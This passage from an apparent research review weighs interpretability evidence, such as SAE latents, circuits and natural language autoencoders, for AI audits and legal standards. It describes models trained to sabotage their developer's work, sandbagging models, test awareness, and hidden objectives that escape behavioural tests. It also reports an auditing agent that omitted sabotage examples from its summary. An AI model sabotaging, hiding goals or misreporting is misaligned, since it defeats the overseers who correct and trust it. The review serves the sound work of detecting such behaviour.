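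This approach suits audits that end in a presence claim someone can check directly. A developer investigating why a model recommends bottled water, or why a classifier works suspiciously well, has little to lose by looking at the active latents first. The approach doesn't suit absence claims, or a monitor that must flag a known danger in ordinary traffic, where no one can check every alarm.

Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding unanticipated problems. He thinks most of the value comes from cases where people know what they are worried about but can't get data that isolates it. For example, they might want to distinguish a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what its user believes, when the two usually give the same answer. One commenter doubted that such cases would be common, since developers could put the same effort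 into creating better data.

### Comparing a model with a reference panel

An SAE's list of active latents mostly describes things that any language model would represent. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, try to remove these so that whatever is peculiar to one model stands out. They train a single dictionary of 65,536 latents on the activations of four models at once, which gives each text one shared list of latent strengths $z$. To audit a fifth model with activations $h$, they keep the dictionary fixed and fit only a decoder $D$ that predicts $h$ from $z$. They then train a new SAE on the part that the prediction misses:

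$$r = h - Dz .$$

A goal that someone has planted in the fifth model should end up in $r$, because the four reference models don't have it.

Wu and Che planted three harmless objectives, such as advertising a fictional brand of dessert, in versions of Mistral and Qwen. They ranked the new latents by how much more active each was on transcripts showing the objective than on control transcripts. A latent for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. On Mistral, the best latent for the objective ranked twelfth with an ordinary SAE and ninth with a *crosscoder*, which compares two models through a shared dictionary.

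An auditor who read the top 20 latents would have found the objective with any of the three methods. But the ranking needs transcripts in which the model is already pursuing its objective. The strongest examples for the dessert latent were phrases such as "Consider Lunaria Mousse", which anyone reading the transcripts would have noticed. The experiment shows that the method can locate a known objective inside a model, but not that it can reveal an unknown one. The six runs also don't provide a false alarm rate, since every ranking has a latent in first place, even when the model has no planted objective.

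Wu and Che also report a finding about Qwen that had not been planted. Its residual had a group of latents for emergency powers, suspending news media and putting law and order before individual rights. Suppressing them reduced the share of answers on social issues that Qwen framed in terms of law and order from 100% to 42%, and hardly changed its answers on unrelated subjects. This is good evidence that the latents influence the answers, but weaker evidence that they are peculiar to Qwen. The shared dictionary left 73% of the variance in Qwen's activations unexplained, and 53% even in the other atlas, where Qwen was one of the four reference models. Much of the residual may therefore be ordinary material that the dictionary reconstructs poorly. The method's developers also acknowledge that a flaw shared by all the reference models would look normal.

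### Evidence in developers' own audits

Developers validate the features they cite mainly by testing those features, as Anthropic did with the test-awareness features of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such checks are useful, but they don't give an error rate for the conclusion that the model recognises when it is being tested. To measure that rate, Anthropic would have to apply the same procedure to models known to recognise tests and to models known not to.

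Anthropic has tested the behavioural part of its audits in this way. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and one researcher then had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly. By the rule for a clean record, at 95% confidence, catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%, and clearing both harmless models is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 78%.

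On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but it left these out of its summary and they barely affected its average scores. The researcher found these examples by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues based the audit on behaviour, so its success doesn't validate the feature evidence that Anthropic reports for the same family of models.

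A comparable test of feature evidence would be harder to build. A red team can train a model to behave in a certain way, but it can't be sure how the model represents what it is doing. Taylor and colleagues concede that their sandbagging models may not have represented themselves as deliberately underperforming. To test a claim such as the one that Claude Mythos 5 is aware its reckless actions are transgressive, the organisers of an auditing game would need a model that takes the same actions without this awareness, and an independent way to confirm that the awareness is absent.

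In 2026, Anthropic also introduced *natural language autoencoders*, which describe activations in English sentences instead of a list of latents. As Šekrst and Geld explain, the method uses two modified copies of the model. The first turns an activation into a short description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The method removes the separate step of labelling latents, but a description can still explain an activation wrongly even when it contains enough information to identify it.

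The method has produced leads that people could check. Descriptions of early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. Anthropic recommends reading the descriptions for general themes and corroborating them with other methods.

Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator might treat the lack of an incriminating description as exoneration. That would be no safer than relying on an inactive latent. The reconstructions capture about 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, and each autoencoder reads only one layer, so the relevant information could be in the part of that layer's activation that the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct, or in another layer.

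## Whether the evidence meets scientific and legal standards

To avoid that mistake, a regulator needs a standard for deciding what evidence from features proves. Researchers proposed several scientific standards in 2026, and US courts have long had legal standards for expert evidence.

### Falsifiability, reproducibility and prediction

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, set three criteria for interpretability claims. A claim is falsifiable if a test could in principle show it to be wrong. It is reproducible if repeated runs and slightly changed inputs lead to the same mechanism. It is predictive if it implies how the model will behave in conditions that nobody has tried yet. They rate four families of methods:

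| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which decide by way of concepts that experts chose | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show the words a model draws on | No | No | No |
| Linear probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

They don't explain how they scored the methods, but they give reasons for doubting SAEs. Editing a feature often changes several behaviours, and the same edit can affect similar inputs differently. Several features may also seem to influence one behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the real cause. In one experiment they cite, a "refusal" feature that researchers had found with chat-formatted text failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

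Reproducibility alone doesn't establish what a feature means. Suppose a translation model translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine "el", and in its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that fires on these sentences could mean "doctor" or "male". Both readings fit any text like the training data, but only the first implies that the model infers gender from profession. To choose between them, the auditor needs texts on which the two readings predict different results, such as a sentence about a female doctor.

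The ratings are too coarse to decide a particular audit. The "no" for reproducibility is fair for a dictionary as a whole, but about half of the latents in one GPT-2 SAE reappeared in almost every retraining. The "yes" for probes holds when the dataset is fixed, because a logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights then has a single best solution and the random seed hardly matters. A probe trained on different examples may respond to something else.

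Falsifiability is also a property of claims more than of methods. One good counterexample would refute the claim "the model represents deception nowhere", but a failed search can't refute "the model represents deception somewhere", because the representation might be in a place nobody looked. The absence claim is therefore the better scientific hypothesis if falsifiability is the only criterion, although the evidence for it is usually worse. A falsifiable claim is credible only if it has passed a test that would probably have exposed an error, and for an absence claim that test has to include a positive control.

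### Different evidence for different claims

Lamsiyah and colleagues rate each claim separately, so the same study can have good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. This is a condensed version of their scheme:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label is right | It fits selected activating texts | It predicts firings on new texts | It also holds up on near misses and separates the latent from similar ones |
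| The latent predicts an outcome | A correlation in the training data | Good predictions on new data, compared with a baseline | Good predictions on other kinds of data, with checks for confounding and leakage |
| The model uses the latent's information | The latent fires alongside the behaviour | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | The effect survives controls for reconstruction error and alternative routes |
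| Editing the latent controls the model | A few selected successes | An improvement over a baseline, with side effects measured | The improvement holds against equally tuned alternatives and in varied conditions |

Research on reasoning shows why evidence that steering works has to be kept separate from evidence that a latent's label is correct. Steering a latent may change how a model reasons, which is evidence of control. But the latent might respond to a phrase that often accompanies reasoning, such as "let me check", and not to the reasoning. Researchers can test this by inserting the phrase into text that contains no reasoning, or by rewriting the reasoning without the phrase. If the latent responds to the phrase instead of the reasoning, the label "reasoning" is wrong, even though steering still works.

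Results can also depend heavily on the test conditions. In one experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalyse, editing a sentiment circuit in Gemma-2-2B raised the model's F1 on a sentiment test from 45 to 82 with one prompt template, but only from 86 to 89 with another. An auditor who reported only the first result would make the circuit seem far more influential. The second template may have left less room for improvement, but the experiment can't show whether that is the reason.

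Under this scheme, Anthropic's evidence about test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is moderate at best. To place it in the stronger column, Anthropic would have to distinguish test awareness from the recognition of artificial-looking text.

The scheme sets no numerical thresholds, so two reviewers could disagree about whether a label had survived enough near misses. A bigger gap for auditors is that all four rows cover claims that something is present, and none covers claims that something is absent. A row for absence might count an inactive latent as weak evidence, or as moderate evidence if the latent has passed a realistic positive control. Stronger evidence would be the same result from several separately trained dictionaries and from a search that doesn't use SAEs.

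### Proposed audit guidelines

Two papers published in 2023 and 2024 gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that they could not be compared because their methods differed. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue that the field needs common rules for checking its experiments.

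One proposal is an online platform where researchers can post and discuss results that don't fit into papers, such as failed replications, criticisms and unfinished experiments. Experts would turn recurring lessons into guidelines and continuously revise them. The platform would also trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions that support it, and warn people who follow the claim if one of these turns out to be false. This tracing would suit SAE audits, which depend on a chain of separate links. For example, if someone found that a latent's label was wrong, the platform could alert everyone relying on that label.

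To address known weaknesses of SAEs, Lan and colleagues recommend that auditors measure a latent's recall, use interventions to check whether absorption explains its misses, retrain the SAE with several seeds, and compare its features with those from random models. But they deliberately keep their guidelines minimal, with no minimum recall or number of seeds, because they worry about imposing arbitrary thresholds on a young field.

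A guideline could catch findings that depend on the choice of measure. Suppose a study claims to have found the components that a medical model uses to label a case "urgent", and measures their effect by the probability of that word. Auditors repeat the analysis using the difference between the scores for "urgent" and "non-urgent", and several components no longer seem to matter. This can happen because the probability of "urgent" also depends on the scores of all the other words. If the two labels each have a score of 2 and a third word has a score of 3, the probability of "urgent" is about 21%. An edit that lowers only the third word's score to 0 raises that probability to 47%, although the model still has no preference between the two labels.

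Lan and colleagues also suggest that software could help grade claims, and sketch a system that converts a circuit's minimality score into a letter grade. Such grades can be misleading. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) scored three methods for marking AI-written text on 12 criteria worth 60 points in total. One method scored exactly 40, enough to count as conditionally ready for forensic use, even though its detector missed 25 of 30 watermarked texts and paraphrasing removed the watermark from every text the detector had initially caught.

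Tamim and Khan had also set three mandatory requirements, and this method passed all of them. An SAE grade could fail in the same way, because a dictionary might score well for stability, labels and documentation but lack the latent that an absence claim depends on. High scores elsewhere would not make up for that, so a guideline for absence claims needs a minimum specifically for coverage and recall.

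All of this is still a proposal. Lan and colleagues haven't yet gathered users or tried the platform, and they write that nobody should rely on an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

### Daubert and Rule 702

US federal judges decide whether a jury may hear scientific evidence. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave them factors to consider, which Tamim and Khan list as testability, peer review and publication, the known or potential error rate, the existence of controlling standards, and general acceptance. Judges use the factors as a guide, so a method doesn't have to satisfy all five. Some state courts, and courts in other countries, apply different tests.

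Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case.

An expert might cite an active SAE latent as evidence that a model recognised it was being tested. The expert can test parts of this claim by checking whether the latent fires on tests but not on similar prompts that aren't tests, and whether suppressing it changes the model's behaviour. "Recognised" is harder to test, because the expert would first have to say what result would count against it. The statement that Claude Mythos 5 is "aware" that an action is transgressive has the same problem.

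Peer review gives the expert some support because conferences have published papers on SAEs. Some of those papers make serious criticisms, which a judge could also consider. But peer review of a method doesn't cover its use on one latent in one model. Developers often report their own findings in system cards, and outsiders can't repeat an analysis of a model whose weights are private.

The error rate is probably the expert's greatest difficulty. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025), which concerns companies' information systems, treats the error rate in *Daubert* as something that can be estimated by statistical validation. It multiplies the success rates of independent steps, so seven steps that are each 90% reliable are only 48% reliable together. The expert could attempt this for an SAE, but would need success rates measured for each step with this latent and this model.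 Average scores from artificial data or other latents can't replace these measurements. A single overall error rate also combines false alarms with misses, and a court would need to know which kind of error was likely.

The expert could measure the latent's recall and false positive rate on texts that people have labelled. This would give an error rate for the statement "this latent detects prompts that look like tests", but not for "the model recognises tests", which also depends on whether the model uses the information and whether the latent responds to something else that tests have in common.

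The expert would have few controlling standards to cite. Lan and colleagues write that the field has no widely accepted and consistently enforced approach to auditing, and some basic terms, such as a match between two latents, have no agreed definition. An expert could choose whichever definition helped the case and still follow a published method.

General acceptance depends on the claim. Many researchers, including some critics of SAEs, accept them as a way to generate hypotheses. Researchers agree much less on whether an active latent proves that the concept in its label is present, and the evidence gives little reason to accept an inactive latent as proof that the concept is absent.

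An expert could therefore defend a narrow statement much more easily. For example, the expert could testify that a latent fired on 90 of 100 marked test prompts and 2 of 100 matched ordinary prompts, and that it fired on the prompt in question. The other side could then challenge the choice of prompts. To testify about what the model recognised, the expert would also have to show that the method reliably supports that inference.

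### Foundational validity

In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed several forensic methods, including fingerprint comparison. It called a method foundationally valid if empirical studies had shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels suited to its intended use. Whether an examiner had applied the method properly in a given case was a separate question. For methods that rely on human judgement, PCAST wanted studies in which many examiners decide cases with known answers.

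An SAE easily passes the repeatability part of this test, since the same weights, settings and text should activate the same latents each time. Reproducibility is much weaker, because another analyst who trains a new SAE or requests new labels may get a different result. To measure accuracy, researchers would need many auditors to examine many models, some with the property in question and some without it.

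Auditing games are an early form of this test, but they have included far too few harmless models to establish the foundational validity of SAE audits. To show with 95% confidence that auditors falsely accuse fewer than 1% of harmless models, an organiser would need about 300 harmless models and no false accusations. *AuditBench* has no harmless models, and the sandbagging game had only three.

Tamim and Khan warn that courts could admit watermark evidence without adequate scientific validation. They cite a 2009 report by the US National Research Council, which found that courts had done this for decades with fingerprints, bite marks and hair comparisons. The same warning applies to readable latents, because a label that sounds right may persuade a jury more than a table of error rates would.

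### The stalled rule on machine-generated evidence

US rule-makers have also considered a rule specifically for machine output. Proposed Rule 707 would subject it to the same admissibility standard as expert testimony (Stone, *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence*), but only when the output amounts to an expert opinion (Bloomberg Law, *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls*, 2026).

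Public comment on the proposed rule closed in February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the proposal, and Bloomberg Law reported that any version of it was more than three years from taking effect. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026, and the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant.

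The rule's supporters worry that a party could offer machine output through a non-expert witness or with only a certificate of authenticity. One submission in the U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) called this unlikely, because presenting such technical evidence would be risky even with an expert.

The stalled proposal probably matters little for SAE evidence presented by an expert, since Rule 702 would apply anyway. It would matter more if someone tried to submit a list of active latents and their labels without an expert. The software's log might correctly show that latent 2,782 fired with a strength of 6.1, but the label would be an interpretation generated by another system.

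The existing rules already make a related distinction between authentication and reliability, though not very clearly. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate evidence by showing that a process or system produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the complaint that this wording confuses the two. It also discusses an October 2025 memo that warned of unintended consequences if rule-makers abolished the rule. For an SAE, showing that the software ran correctly would authenticate the activation values but would not establish whether the labels are accurate.

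### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act deals more with documentation and explanation than with admissibility. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) quotes the relevant parts from the version with the 2026 amendments. Under Annex IV, providers of high-risk systems must describe the system's "general logic" and assess the technical measures needed to help people interpret its outputs. Under Article 86, people subject to certain automated decisions have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

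Mahale regards interpretability research as the obvious source for such material, but the quoted provisions don't mention circuits or SAEs. A provider might try to describe a system's general logic through its design, inputs and decision rules. A person refused a loan probably also needs to know which facts counted against them, and a list of active latents may not show this. A provider that cites a latent as a reason for the decision is claiming that the model used the latent's information, and should have causal evidence for that claim.

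Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to interpret a system's output correctly. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that the article sets no threshold for how faithful an explanation must be. A provider could offer a picture of the model's attention and arguably comply, even though overseers could learn little from it about how the model reached its answer.

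Seth and Sankarapu focus mainly on rules that expect evidence that a model has no hidden objective. They argue that behavioural tests can't provide this, because a model that hides an objective throughout testing leaves the same record as a model without one. The same argument applies to an SAE that has no latent for the objective.

They conclude that evidence from a model's internals is necessary for such claims but not yet mature enough to settle them. They would add linear probes, activation patching and comparisons before and after training to voluntary pre-release testing, but they don't list SAEs. They cite deception probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a 1% false positive rate, but deception probes were much less reliable in the sandbagging game. Good results on known scenarios may therefore not carry over to an unfamiliar model.

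### When analysts make different choices

An explanation filed with a regulator should not depend on which competent analyst prepared it. In August 2026, Mahale tested whether this holds for *circuits*, the sets of connections inside a model that supposedly carry out a particular task. The test used GPT-2 small and the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary".

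Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make: the method for finding the circuit, the way of disabling connections, the altered text used for comparison, the measure of success, the rule for setting the circuit's size, the prompt format and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run. That run had 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven circuit-finding methods crashed every time, leaving 15,840.

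No circuit passed the size rule in 8,279 of these combinations, so only 7,561 produced a claim. Fixed code, without a language model, turned each circuit into a short statement for a human overseer. Each statement described the circuit as mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and as sparse, moderate or distributed. All nine possible statements occurred.

The *flip rate* is the probability that two randomly chosen combinations lead to different statements. If $n_c$ of the $N$ combinations produce statement $c$, it is

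$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)} .$$

The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim, at 41.1%, was that the circuit is distributed and mainly in the early layers. The next most common, at 28.5%, was that it is sparse and mainly in the late layers.

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether a provider may file such a claim. Let $\pi^*$ be the share of analyses that produce the modal claim. The claim is *filable* at tolerance $\alpha$ if

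$$\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha .$$

Even a tolerance of 20% would require at least 80% of analyses to agree, so 41.1% is far too low. A simpler statement meant for a person affected by a decision had only two versions and also failed, with 72.9% agreement.

Standardising one choice didn't solve the problem. The measure of success mattered most, but fixing it lowered the flip rate only to 59.4%. Fixing the seed made almost no difference. Comparing only circuits of the same size reduced the flip rate most. When the statement also left out size and named only the layers, the rate was 27.1%.

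The circuits did contain information about the task. With size held fixed, statements about them flipped on 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. This advantage came from circuits of up to 200 connections. From 500 to 2,000 connections, statements about random circuits were more consistent, because a large random circuit touches nearly every part of the model and so almost always gets the same description. Agreement can therefore be high simply because a statement is too vague to be wrong.

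### How far the disagreement goes

One objection is that the different circuits might be interchangeable versions of the same mechanism. Typical pairs shared only 4% of their connections, but they could still have behaved alike. Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same examples right. They agreed on 60.3% of examples, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

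$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} ,$$

so chance alone would have produced about 59.7% agreement. The circuits were right about equally often, but mostly not on the same examples.

This answers the objection only in part. A third of the circuits had ten connections, and circuits of that size were right about 51% of the time. If guessing between the two names gives 50%, these circuits barely perform the task, and a competent analyst would be unlikely to submit them as evidence. The largest circuits were about 95% accurate and agreed on about 92% of examples. Their kappa was also close to zero, because kappa excludes agreement that follows from high accuracy alone.

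The 73.2% figure is also not the probability that two real analysts would disagree, because it weights every surviving combination equally, whereas analysts tend to use familiar settings. Of the surviving combinations, 52% used one measure of success that was meant to account for a quarter of them. The 41.1% excludes combinations that produced no circuit. With those included, the most common statement came from 3,107 of 15,840 combinations, or about 20%.

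The thresholds also don't quite match. Mahale counts a flip rate above 20% as unstable, but a claim with exactly 80% agreement has a flip rate of at least 32%. The remaining 27.1% therefore doesn't show that the claim about layers would fail the filing rule if everyone used circuits of the same size.

Filability also measures only agreement between analyses, so a false claim would pass if every analysis shared the same error, just as two SAEs can absorb "poodle" in the same way. A provider could also improve its score by listing fewer alternative methods. Mahale tries to prevent this by requiring the provider to include every option that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, but someone would still have to check the list.

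The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared.

### Applying the test to SAE features

The percentages for circuits don't apply to SAE features. Two auditors who use the same published SAE on the same text will see the same latents fire, so any disagreement begins with which latents they choose and how they interpret the labels. They may disagree more if they train their own SAEs, because the training seed can change which latents an SAE learns. The seed barely mattered for circuits because it only selected prompts.

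The procedure itself suits SAE audits well. An auditor can list the defensible options for the layer, SAE design, width, L0, firing threshold, ranking rule and labelling model, run the audit with each combination, and report how often the conclusion stays the same. Three widths, three L0 values, three seeds, two thresholds and two labelling models would require 108 audits. With ready-made SAEs, labelling accounts for most of the cost, so an auditor could at least vary the threshold, the ranking rule and the labelling model.

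The filing rule needs to change before anyone uses it for absence claims. Suppose a model represents a rare concept, but only one SAE in ten has a latent for it. Nine audits in ten would find nothing, so the false claim "the model does not represent this concept" would pass at a tolerance of 10%. If the auditor instead discarded every audit that found no latent, as Mahale discarded combinations that produced no circuit, the remaining audits would all support the claim that the model represents the concept, and the reader would not learn that 90% had found nothing. The auditor should report every audit, but count a negative result towards an absence claim only if that SAE detected the concept in a positive control.
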